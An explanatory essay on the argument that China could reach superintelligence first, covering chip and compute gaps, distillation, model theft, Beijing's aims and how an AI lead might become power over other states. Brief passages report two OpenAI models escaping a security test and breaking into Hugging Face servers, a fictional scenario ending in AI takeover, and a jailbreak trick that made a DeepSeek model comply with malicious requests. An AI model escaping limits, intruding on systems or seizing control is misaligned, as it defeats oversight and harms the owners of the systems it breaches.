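# If China reaches superintelligence first: military power, instability and AI-enabled totalitarian control

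## The argument and the terms it uses

Some researchers, US officials and AI companies argue that if China's government had superintelligent AI before anyone else, it could overpower other states and control its own population permanently. Others reply that Beijing is not trying to build it first, or that a lead in AI would not bring dominance. A third group thinks an American rush to stay ahead is the greater danger. The disagreement is partly about facts, but it also arises because the writers use the same terms for different things and often combine several claims into one.

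### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most cognitive work about as well as skilled people. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including research and strategy. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that such AI might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs.

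Not everyone distinguishes AGI from superintelligence. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which reports to Congress each year, described AGI as AI that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is what others call superintelligence. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, prefers "powerful AI" or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains the second phrase as machines with Nobel-level ability in many fields that can build things on their own, without stopping. The differences matter when someone says that China is "racing to AGI", because a government can want AI that runs a factory as well as a good engineer without wanting AI that out-thinks every human.

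Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces its more capable successors. If AI did all of that research, each generation might build a better one sooner than the last did, and the result could be an intelligence explosion, a very fast rise in capability. Rendall and colleagues include hardware in the loop as well as software, with AI helping to design better chips and make more of them. They cite the philosopher David Thorstad for one of the strongest cases against the idea, and they concede that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything.

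A lead is the number of months by which one country's best AI is ahead of another's. A gap is the difference in what the two countries' AI systems can do at the same moment. The faster AI is improving, the bigger the gap a given lead produces. Suppose a single number could measure capability, and it doubled every *T* months. A country with a lead of *L* months would then have systems 2^(*L*/*T*) times as capable as its rival's. A six-month lead gives a factor of about 1.4 if capability doubles once a year, and a factor of 64 if it doubles every month.

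No single number measures a lead in AI, and Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities a "lead" refers to, how large it is and how long it lasts. Still, the speed of progress matters greatly to the argument, because the same lead in time produces a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* that a lead of one to three years could be militarily decisive, and that "mere months" might be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion.

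The remaining distinction is between authoritarian and totalitarian rule. An ordinary authoritarian government forbids challenges to its rule but largely leaves people alone to run businesses, worship and complain at home, as long as they keep out of politics. A totalitarian government watches and directs nearly all of life and leaves no room for organised opposition. The difference is one of degree, and governments move in both directions. The argument does not depend on China being fully totalitarian today. The worry is that AI would let the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which rules the country, go much further than any government has yet managed, and that the result would be lock-in, meaning a situation that is nearly impossible to change for a very long time.

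### Where AI stands in December 2026

The American companies Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2), OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) and Google (Gemini 4) make the strongest publicly available models. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but these are some months behind the American models. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) estimated the American lead to be "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain. The best models work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved long-open problems in mathematics. They can also find flaws in software and chain them into working attacks.

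AI writes most of the code at the leading American companies and does a growing share of their research. Anthropic wrote in May that developers increasingly use AI to speed up work on new models. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably already visible, because AI engineering relies so heavily on coding agents. Amodei wrote in 2026 that "powerful AI" is likely if current trends hold for another year or two.

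### Five claims

The argument about China comes apart into five claims.

1. China could reach superintelligence first. Chinese companies are behind, but people who make this claim think China could close the distance by stealing or copying American models, getting hold of restricted chips, and building power stations and data centres faster than the United States can.
2. A lead would give China power over other states. At the extreme it would amount to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a technological superiority great enough to achieve complete world domination.
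3. The prospect of a wide gap is itself destabilising. A government that expects to fall hopelessly behind has a reason to sabotage or attack its rival while it still can.
4. The Chinese government would use AI for total control at home, with machines doing the watching and enforcing that now take large numbers of people.
5. That control could last, and could spread to other countries by conquest, by pressure or through the sale of the technology.

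None of these claims implies any of the others. For example, China could reach superintelligence first and still gain little abroad. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. They also cite other analysts who expect espionage to soon erase any advantage.

A wide gap, or the expectation of one, could also start a war that nobody could win, because frightened governments act on what they believe. Rendall and colleagues argue that fears of a nuclear first strike, even if unjustified, might make states quick to launch their own weapons in a crisis.

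China may not need to lead in AI to repress its own people. A security ministry might be able to transcribe every phone call and score it for signs of dissent using AI a year or two behind the world's best. If so, an American lead would do little for people living in China, even if it helped Taiwan or Japan. Control could also be complete but brief, since a later leader might loosen it or the AI systems that enforce it might stop obeying the party.

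The worst outcome is a lasting totalitarian order that Beijing imposes on other countries. For that to happen, China would have to reach superintelligence first, gain power over other states, build total control at home, and make that control last and spread. If each of these four steps had an even chance and they were independent, the probability of all four would be one in sixteen, or about 6%. Those odds are made up for illustration, and the steps are surely related. A fast intelligence explosion, for example, would make both a lead more valuable and automated policing more capable, which raises the combined probability. Still, someone can find every step plausible and think the whole outcome unlikely. War could come about without most of these steps, since the fear of falling behind would be enough to cause it.

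Writers who warn of "instability" can also mean nearly opposite things by it. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic worry most about a close race, in which each side cuts corners on safety because the other is weeks behind. Rendall and colleagues share that worry but also fear that one side will see the other about to gain a permanent lead. A policy that widens the American lead might ease the pressure to cut corners while giving Beijing more reason to strike. Bauschard asks Amodei directly how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants it to have.

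Much of the reasoning applies to any country. If superintelligence would give China power over others, it would do the same for the United States, and Rendall and colleagues note that an American monopoly could empower dictators inside America. To conclude from the five claims that the United States ought to race, one must also assume that racing reduces the danger from China by more than it adds to the danger of war or of AI that no government controls.

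### Where the argument came from

The worry about China builds on an older idea, that whoever builds superintelligence first, whether a government or a private group, could take over the world. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced the notion of a decisive strategic advantage to a wide readership and remains the standard reference for this possibility.

In 2017, China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American companies used the news. The New Yorker reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman warned American intelligence officers that year of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. After ChatGPT was released in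 late 2022, three ideas caught on among Biden administration officials: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. Together, these ideas supported restricting China's supply of advanced chips, which the administration had already begun to do in October 2022.

Aschenbrenner's essay of June 2024 set out the whole argument in one place, covering Chinese theft of American research, a military lead comparable only with nuclear weapons, and a resulting dictatorship that no coup or revolt could end. He largely took the speed and scale of a future Chinese effort for granted. He was more careful about motives, writing that he did not know the CCP's intentions and that it might even behave responsibly with superintelligence, but that the record of such regimes made it unwise to count on that. Shortly afterwards he launched a hedge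 fund, now reportedly managing more than $1.5 billion, which invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, the industries that would profit from the build-out he had called for.

In November 2024 the USCC put the argument to Congress as a formal proposal. The first of the ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024) was that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. The commission also wanted the executive branch to have authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which gives an order priority over others. All twelve commissioners voted to approve the report.

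The recommendation sets out what America should buy and offers no evidence about what China is doing. Commissioners discussed the race for AGI with reporters instead. Jacob Helberg, who was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of the defence contractor Palantir, told Reuters, in a story ThePrint carried, that "China is racing towards AGI" and that countries quick to exploit a new technology often shift the balance of power. Michael Kuiken made a more modest case to Axios (2025), saying that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover.

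Two years later the commission's concerns look more practical. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has a chapter on China's efforts to control every layer of AI technology, from silicon wafers to finished models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) highlights AI proposals to vet Chinese open-weight models before Americans use them in critical infrastructure and other sensitive settings, and to make exporters certify that chip sales to China do not reduce American supply.

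By then the AI companies had become the argument's most prominent proponents. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which treats AI-enabled repression by the CCP as one of the main dangers. Anthropic followed in May with its paper on what 2028 might look like with and without a large American lead. In it, Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and describes an unending contest for advantage instead. Anthropic has a commercial stake in the argument, since the chip controls and limits on model access it asks for would hold back its Chinese competitors. That stake is a reason to check Anthropic's evidence, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

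In September Amodei changed his emphasis and called on the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to do so and paused training of its most capable models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Amodei kept the China argument, however. He also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them, and Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

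The main critics object for different reasons. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that US-linked actors built the story of a race to superintelligence almost by themselves. The China specialists Matt Sheehan, Kyle Chan and Samm Sacks think that story rests on a misreading of Chinese policy or serves other agendas. Fearon doubts that superintelligence would undo nuclear deterrence. Rendall and colleagues take the dangers of superintelligence seriously and think racing towards it is the worst response.

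## How China could reach superintelligence first, and whether it is trying to

To reach superintelligence first, Chinese companies would have to overtake American rivals that have better models and far more computing power. They have several ways to narrow the gap, but most would at best bring them level. It is also unclear how much Beijing wants superintelligence.

### Models, chips, electricity and money

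In May 2026, Anthropic estimated the American lead at several months or more. That estimate covers only models that outsiders can test, and companies in both countries hold some back, so the true lead could be longer or shorter than it appears. In April, Anthropic released Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, only to selected partners, and it thinks Chinese companies are starting to keep their best models to themselves. Anthropic also has a commercial stake, so its numbers need checking against what people with other interests have said.

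The gap is widest in computing power, or compute. Anthropic cites an analysis of product roadmaps in which Huawei, the Chinese maker of AI chips, produces 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's percentage can fall even if its output grows, as long as Nvidia's grows faster. Google and Amazon also make their own chips, which add to the American total. Anthropic cites another study in which the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightens its restrictions. That gap is smaller than the one between Huawei and Nvidia, presumably because the study counts all the chips each country can use, including the many foreign chips that Chinese companies use.

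Five months earlier, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, had given a Senate subcommittee figures that imply a much bigger gap. Citing testimony by Commerce Department officials, he said in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra 2025) that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that American companies probably had a hundred times as many made. Multiplied together, these figures suggest a ratio of around 400, whereas the Huawei analysis gives 25 for 2026. The two comparisons cover different years and different companies, but that seems unlikely to explain a sixteenfold difference. It seems safe to conclude that the American advantage in chip production is more than ten to one, but how much more is unclear.

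Chinese officials and scholars, who have no reason to flatter American policy, also acknowledge that China is behind in parts of AI. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that China had shortcomings in "basic theory and key core technologies" and must "face up to the gap". In *The Stronger AI Becomes, What Do We Need More?*, an essay for a Communist Party theory magazine, Yang Jianlei (2026) concedes that China still depends on others for high-end training chips, that its software for running AI on domestic chips is incomplete, and that it needs more basic researchers.

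China has a large advantage in electricity supply. Chhabra said that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added. China's grid keeps 80–100% more capacity than it needs, against about 15% for American regional grids, so a new data centre in China can use spare capacity, while one in the United States may have to wait for a connection. The raw comparison exaggerates China's advantage because much of its new capacity is wind and solar, which run well below their rated output most of the time, but the advantage would still be large after correcting for this.

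The two countries are closer in talent. China trains far more scientists and engineers, while the United States attracts many of the best from abroad, including from China. The United States has a large lead in funding. Zhipu AI, one of the leading Chinese developers, raised a total of about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock-market listing. Transformer compares that with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone put into OpenAI. The Chinese government has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and semiconductors, but American companies are spending hundreds of billions on data centres.

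Chinese models are much closer to American ones than these figures suggest. Anthropic attributes this to Chinese companies getting round American chip controls and harvesting the answers of American models. If that is right, closing these loopholes would widen the gap. But it would do less if Chinese engineers have also learned to get more out of each chip, or if following takes fewer resources than leading. Nobody knows how much each factor contributes, because nobody has seen the Chinese companies work without the loopholes.

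### Getting more chips

China's own factories are the slowest route and the hardest one for Washington to shut permanently. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and export rules keep them out of China. Without them, Chhabra said, Chinese factories struggle to make chips of the 7-nanometre generation or better in large numbers. They also fall short on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies data to an AI chip.

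Yang thinks outside pressure may eventually help China, because shortages force its engineers to rethink chip designs and software, and its huge industrial economy gives them plenty of problems to practise on. Anthropic replies that Beijing spent heavily on chips for years before export controls began and still has not caught up. Both could be right over different periods. Chip factories take years to build and longer to perfect, so if superintelligence is two years away, China's domestic chips will hardly affect who gets there first. If it is fifteen years away, China's electricity and industry could matter more than its present shortage of chips.

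Smuggling is a quicker way to get advanced chips. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China. According to US government and press reports that Anthropic cites, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its latest model on chips that American rules bar from sale there. Smugglers need middlemen and false paperwork, and better-funded enforcement would make both more expensive. They can also divert only a share of what American companies produce, so smuggling narrows the gap in compute, but China would find it very hard to take the lead that way.

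Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in data centres in Southeast Asia, on American chips they could not legally import. This breaks no American law, because the export rules cover the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close the loophole, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May. Renting is also risky for a government that wants to reach superintelligence first, because in a crisis Washington could press the host country to switch the computers off.

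Finally, Washington could let China buy the chips. Nvidia calls the controls misguided. David Sacks, when he was President Trump's AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. Chhabra asked senators to oppose exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company, quoted by Anthropic, said the effect of supplying such chips would be "huge, really huge". Nvidia gains from sales to China and Anthropic gains from blocking them, so the executive's remark may be the most useful evidence here.

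### Copying or stealing American models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company sends the stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The new model picks up abilities that cost the first developer far more to create. Companies routinely do this with their own models. Anthropic calls it a "distillation attack" when a company does this to a competitor's model without permission, through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic quotes a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese companies use distillation as a shortcut, to avoid building their own supply of training data.

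American companies can try to spot the accounts used for distillation and share what they learn, and a House committee has approved a bill against the practice. Distillation also takes a fair amount of compute, so tighter chip controls would hurt it too. The main limit is that a model trained on another model's answers learns what that model can already do, and the copying company has to wait until the original's owner gives outsiders access. Distillation can therefore keep a company close behind the leader for years without putting it ahead.

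Access to American models could help less directly. Chinese researchers can use them to write code and run experiments, which speeds up their own work and could in principle produce something new. It also makes Chinese progress depend on how much American companies are willing to sell, and to whom.

Stealing a model outright means copying its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its maker's permission, remove its safeguards and build on it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on security at American AI laboratories, concludes that the CCP has almost certainly penetrated all the leading ones. Even if this is true, a spy inside a company may not be able to steal its best model. If Chinese agencies regularly obtained the newest weights, Chinese models would probably trail American ones by less than they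 do.

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, depicts a theft of this kind. Beijing brings its AI companies together in 2026 and concentrates their chips at one heavily guarded site. It still falls behind, so early in 2027 its spies steal the weights of the best American model. The stolen model speeds up Chinese research, but China has less compute to run it on and stays a couple of months behind. China does not reach superintelligence first in either of the scenario's two endings. In one of them, the theft has left the United States with such a small lead that American leaders, afraid of losing it, press on with a model they have good reason to distrust, and the AI systems eventually take over.

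Stealing an American model would bring China level with the United States only at first. Both sides would then have the same model, but the side with more chips could run more copies of it to do research, and that advantage would compound under recursive self-improvement. Theft would put China ahead only if combined with something else, such as sabotage of the American project or an American decision to stop.

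The United States could use the same method. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China builds it first.

### A better method, or an American pause

A Chinese laboratory might instead find a way to build far more capable AI with far fewer chips. Yang wants China to give up what he calls the Western "violent aesthetics" of piling up chips and electricity, and look for an approach better suited to its strengths. Some prominent Chinese scientists doubt that ever-larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, think real AGI needs a body and experience of the physical world.

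Anthropic responds that better algorithms multiply the value of compute rather than replace it. Finding them also takes compute, since researchers have to test many ideas. This argument is persuasive for steady improvements but less so for a complete change of approach, which might depend more on one good idea than on many experiments. Even then, China would have to keep the idea secret, because if American companies learned of a method that made every chip ten times as useful, they would apply it to many more chips than China has. Yang admits that the main theoretical advances in deep learning came from the West, and that Chinese researchers have been better at improving existing approaches than at inventing new ones.

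The remaining route is for the Americans to slow down while China carries on. If the American lead is *L* months of work at China's pace, and American progress drops to a fraction *s* of China's, China catches up after *L*/(1 − *s*) months. With a six-month lead, China would draw level in six months if American work stopped completely, in a year if it continued at half China's speed, and in five years if safety work slowed it to nine-tenths of China's speed.

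Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes the related argument that the effect of safety measures on the race is "so small that even the sign is uncertain". The formula supports this for modest measures but not for a long pause. It also assumes that Chinese progress is independent of American progress. If Anthropic is right about distillation, that assumption is wrong, because during an American pause Chinese companies would soon run out of better American models to copy. A pause would therefore help them less if more of their progress came from copying.

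Beijing shows no sign of joining a slowdown in AI development. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reported that it rejected the American companies' September call for one. This refusal shows that China would keep building AI, but not that it would keep building towards superintelligence.

### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic's paper of May 2026 describes two possible worlds in 2028, which differ mainly in what the US government does now. In the first, it stops chip smuggling, closes the loophole for rented data centres, limits sales of chipmaking equipment and deters distillation. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China doesn't match a major American advance released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030.

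In the second scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open or relaxes the rules. Chinese models are then only a few months behind American ones, and China gains power by using them more widely. Its companies and government put them to work faster than Americans do, its hackers get further into other countries' infrastructure, and its cheap data centres spread through poorer countries. The paper's introduction warns of China "even overtaking America" in this world, but in the scenario itself Chinese models are close behind and not ahead in any capability.

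So neither scenario describes China reaching superintelligence first. Anthropic argues for controls because a large American lead would have advantages and a small one would be dangerous. Someone could accept that whole argument and still think China very unlikely to get there first.

The 12-to-24-month figure is consistent with the elevenfold advantage in compute. Suppose that capability depended only on compute, and that compute grew *g*-fold each year in both countries. A country with an eleventh of the leader's compute would then be log 11 / log *g* years behind, which is two years if compute grows 3.3-fold annually and one year if it grows 11-fold. But this formula makes the current lead hard to explain, because it is only months even though the compute gap is already large. Anthropic has to attribute most of the difference to loopholes, and its forecast depends on Washington being able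 to close them. Smugglers and account sellers have adapted before, so 12 to 24 months looks more like the lead if Washington fully succeeds than a middle estimate.

The proposals also reflect the company's interests. Chhabra worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, and Transformer, citing WIRED, counts him among the people behind the original chip controls. He may well have supported them because he thought they were right. Still, the figures Anthropic selects all support the same side.

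### What Beijing wants

China's most detailed plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. According to Transformer, it aims to get AI into factories, hospitals, offices and government, with economic growth and an ageing population as the most urgent concerns. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 goes slightly further, saying that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". But the Chinese term for AGI translates more naturally as "general-purpose AI", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a mind that surpasses ours. The government has also made no concerted move to pool the country's scarce chips, which it would probably have to do in any serious attempt to reach superintelligence first.

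Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution writes in *China is running multiple AI races* that Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines, partly because they lack chips and partly because Beijing wants them to. This fits their incentives, since a company that lacks the chips for the biggest training run has good reason to make a cheaper model and sell it to a carmaker. But if the chip shortage is what keeps companies focused on these areas, some might switch to larger training runs once they had more chips.

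CNAS reaches a more mixed conclusion. Its August report considers four interpretations of what is happening in China to judge whether, and how far, the country is pursuing AGI. It finds that a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four is the best description. AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities, but it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and perhaps it never will. This finding is about AGI, a smaller ambition than superintelligence.

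Some Chinese companies sound more like their American counterparts. At a state-backed technology forum in March, Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's AI models, told officials and investors that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend of the coming year and that her field could already see a practical path to it. *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (Chow, 2026) presents her remarks as part of a wider Chinese interest in recursive self-improvement. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), by November Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but mostly not yet in superintelligence.

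A country can reach superintelligence without a national plan. American companies reached the frontier of AI largely on private money, while officials in Washington disagreed about whether AGI was near. If self-improving models work as well as their makers hope, Chinese companies could end up pursuing superintelligence just by trying to improve next year's product. But their shortage of chips makes it hard to get far ahead this way without state help.

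Party and state publications call for China to lead in AI but also express concern about the technology. Yu Xiaohui, who heads a state research academy, describes faster AI development as a strategic question for the country in *Accurately Grasping the Frontier of AI Development and the Competitive Landscape* (2026), published in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal. In July Xi said that AI should run both fast and steadily, like a fine horse. A commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, *Let the Fine Horse of AI Run Both Fast and Steadily* (2026), explained that stability without speed is stagnation and speed without stability is recklessness, a formula that a government can use to justify almost any pace of development.

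The worries have become more specific over the year. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped the limits of a security test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Zhong Yan (2026), in *Who Takes the Blame If AI Gets Out of Control?*, also on *Qiushi*'s website, used the case to argue that loss of control is a real danger and that America's market-led approach makes it worse. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the country's political regime. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argues that Beijing's main fear is people using AI to tear society apart, more than AI turning on people. But The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have also been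 preparing for some of the loss-of-control risks that worry American researchers.

On 16 November, days before Xi and Trump discussed AI in Shenzhen, the journal *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But some Chinese readers take "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. The article may also express the journal's own view without any change in policy, and it doesn't call for slowing down.

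The article makes it harder to say that China's leaders have never thought in these terms, but it is unclear what they would do with the idea. Someone who believes in an intelligence explosion can conclude that nobody should start one, or that it is essential to start one first. *Qiushi* stressed the danger, and two researchers at state institutions have taken a similar view. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences put safety before speed in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). Fan Yaolin, who works at a research centre under the industry ministry, wrote in *What Kind of AGI Do We Need?* (2026) that society should want AGI only if people can observe it, hold someone responsible for it and restrain it.

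Chinese companies have not yet shown the same caution in what they publish. Anthropic says that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of last year. It also cites a finding by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with these companies, but the second finding is a government measurement. The figures suggest that if a Chinese company got ahead, Beijing's stated concerns might not be enough to make it careful.

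### Whether America invented the race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a two-sided race for decisive dominance a "dangerous fiction". He argues that Chinese policy treats AI like electricity, as something to spread through the economy, rather than like the atomic bomb. He adds that the American groups that say otherwise often benefit from doing so, through defence contracts, lighter regulation or limits on competitors. In his view, the belief can also be self-fulfilling, because a government that hears its rival announce a race for dominance has reason to join in.

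Transformer supports the second part with examples from companies that wanted different, even opposite, policies. Mark Zuckerberg raised the threat of Chinese competition in 2018 when senators questioned him about Facebook's misuse of personal data. In 2024 a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian safety bill would let China take the lead. OpenAI's advice to the Trump administration mentioned China more than thirty times, in support of data centres, government purchases of AI and looser copyright rules. These examples show that the argument is useful to many people, but not whether China is racing. One of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors wrote the article, so it is not an independent assessment of his work.

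Several points count against the critique. China's leaders say openly that they want to lead the world in AI, and Anthropic points out that China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly skilled laboratories trying to build the best models. Several of those laboratories' chief executives say they want AGI. Transformer's article came out in the spring, before the *Qiushi* warning and before Zhipu and Tencent spoke so freely about self-improving models. The fact that a plan does not mention AGI is also weak evidence about what a secretive government might do in private, though a project large enough to compete would be hard to hide.

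The armed forces put it more bluntly. In *Striving to Be First on the Intelligentisation Track*, published in the PLA's daily newspaper on 25 November, Zhang Xicheng (2026) wrote that China has no choice but to compete for first place in AI-driven warfare, because whoever falls even slightly behind may never catch up. He was writing about drones, targeting and command networks, and much of the article complains that units with new equipment still think in old ways. The article is good evidence of a military race but weak evidence about superintelligence. Outside the military, *The Idiotic Logic of China's AI Great Leap Forward* (Fang Shimin, 2026) reports that a vice-dean at Peking University promised victory over America in AI within three to five years, thanks to central leadership and national mobilisation. Fang, a long-standing critic of Chinese science, thinks the promise is foolish.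 It is also unclear whether the promise concerns superintelligence, since beating America in AI could mean anything from winning market share to building superintelligence first.

On present evidence, the critics are right that Beijing has no known programme to build superintelligence first, but China is competing for the lead in AI. Those who warn about China can answer that a programme could start later. Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument assumed that the CCP had yet to recognise the importance of AGI, so the absence of a programme now does not refute him. But that assumption also makes his view hard to test, because he can interpret the lack of a programme as a delay and the start of one as confirmation.

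The critique's claim that American talk of a race could help prompt Beijing to join one has the least evidence, though it could matter most. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, was in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

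## How a lead in AI could become power over other states

A country that builds the best AI gains power over other countries only when it uses that AI. At the extreme, it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for being far enough ahead to take over the world. His definition, which Sytsma (2026) quotes in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, counts "other advantages" as well as technological ones.

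This definition of a decisive strategic advantage sets a very high bar. If superintelligence let China take Taiwan and push the US Navy out of the western Pacific, that would transform Asia, but China would still be far from dominating the world. The definition is also about ability, so a government could have a decisive strategic advantage and leave its neighbours alone, though they would have to trust it to keep doing so. Because "other advantages" count, the same AI might be decisive for a country with plenty of factories and allies but not for one without them.

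### From a better model to dominance

The leading state would start by using its AI for AI research, so that its models improve faster than anyone else's. It would then use those models for research in other fields, including weapons. Finally, it would have to manufacture what the models had designed and get soldiers, companies and officials to use it.

Progress probably slows in the later steps, because they depend more on the physical world. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that a company can use improved software in its research almost at once, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. They think a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, where there is little to manufacture.

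Even people who expect superintelligence soon don't assume that a lead in AI would give a state power over others. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider an American government project to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks such AI would probably wipe out humanity. They list turning better AI into a decisive advantage as a separate difficulty from keeping the lead and avoiding war, and leave how to do it for future research.

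### What a lead is worth

The faster AI improves, the bigger the capability gap a given lead produces. If capability grows by a factor of *G* every year in both countries, a country that leads by *L* years has AI that is *G*^*L* times as capable as its rival's.

| Growth per year | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 1-year lead | 2-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.4 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
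| 100-fold | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |

The first row roughly matches the recent situation. Sytsma, of the research organisation RAND, cites an estimate by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson that better software alone has had the same effect as doubling computing power every six months, which makes *G* about 4. If research then ran *m* times as fast, annual growth would be 4^*m*. A speed-up of 1.7 times would be enough for tenfold annual growth, and 3.3 times for hundredfold. Eth and Davidson think that fully automating AI research could plausibly speed up software progress three to six times.

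The formula assumes steady growth, but the gap changes most when the growth rate changes. Suppose a follower is six months behind a leader whose growth suddenly rises from fourfold to a hundredfold a year. Over the next six months the gap widens from twofold to tenfold, because the leader has sped up and the follower hasn't yet. It stays tenfold while both grow at the new pace. If the leader then reaches a limit of the technology, the follower catches up six months later. A large gap could therefore be brief, and the leader would have to use it before it closed.

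It is also hard to say how much military advantage a gap of 10 provides. The gap is measured in the computing power that would give the same performance, and nobody knows how much more of it a navy needs to win a battle. In some tasks a slightly better model might be enough to win every time, while in others the weaker side's AI might already do the job about as well as anything could.

### Whether AI research is speeding up

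Growth could accelerate this much only if AI did most AI research and extra research kept producing gains.

AI is doing more of the research work at OpenAI. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents did well at monitoring training runs (79%) and poorly at writing the code that serves models to users (25%). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, counted 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work in the company's research organisation. People still set the priorities, and they had to step in at least once in over half of the longer tasks that succeeded.

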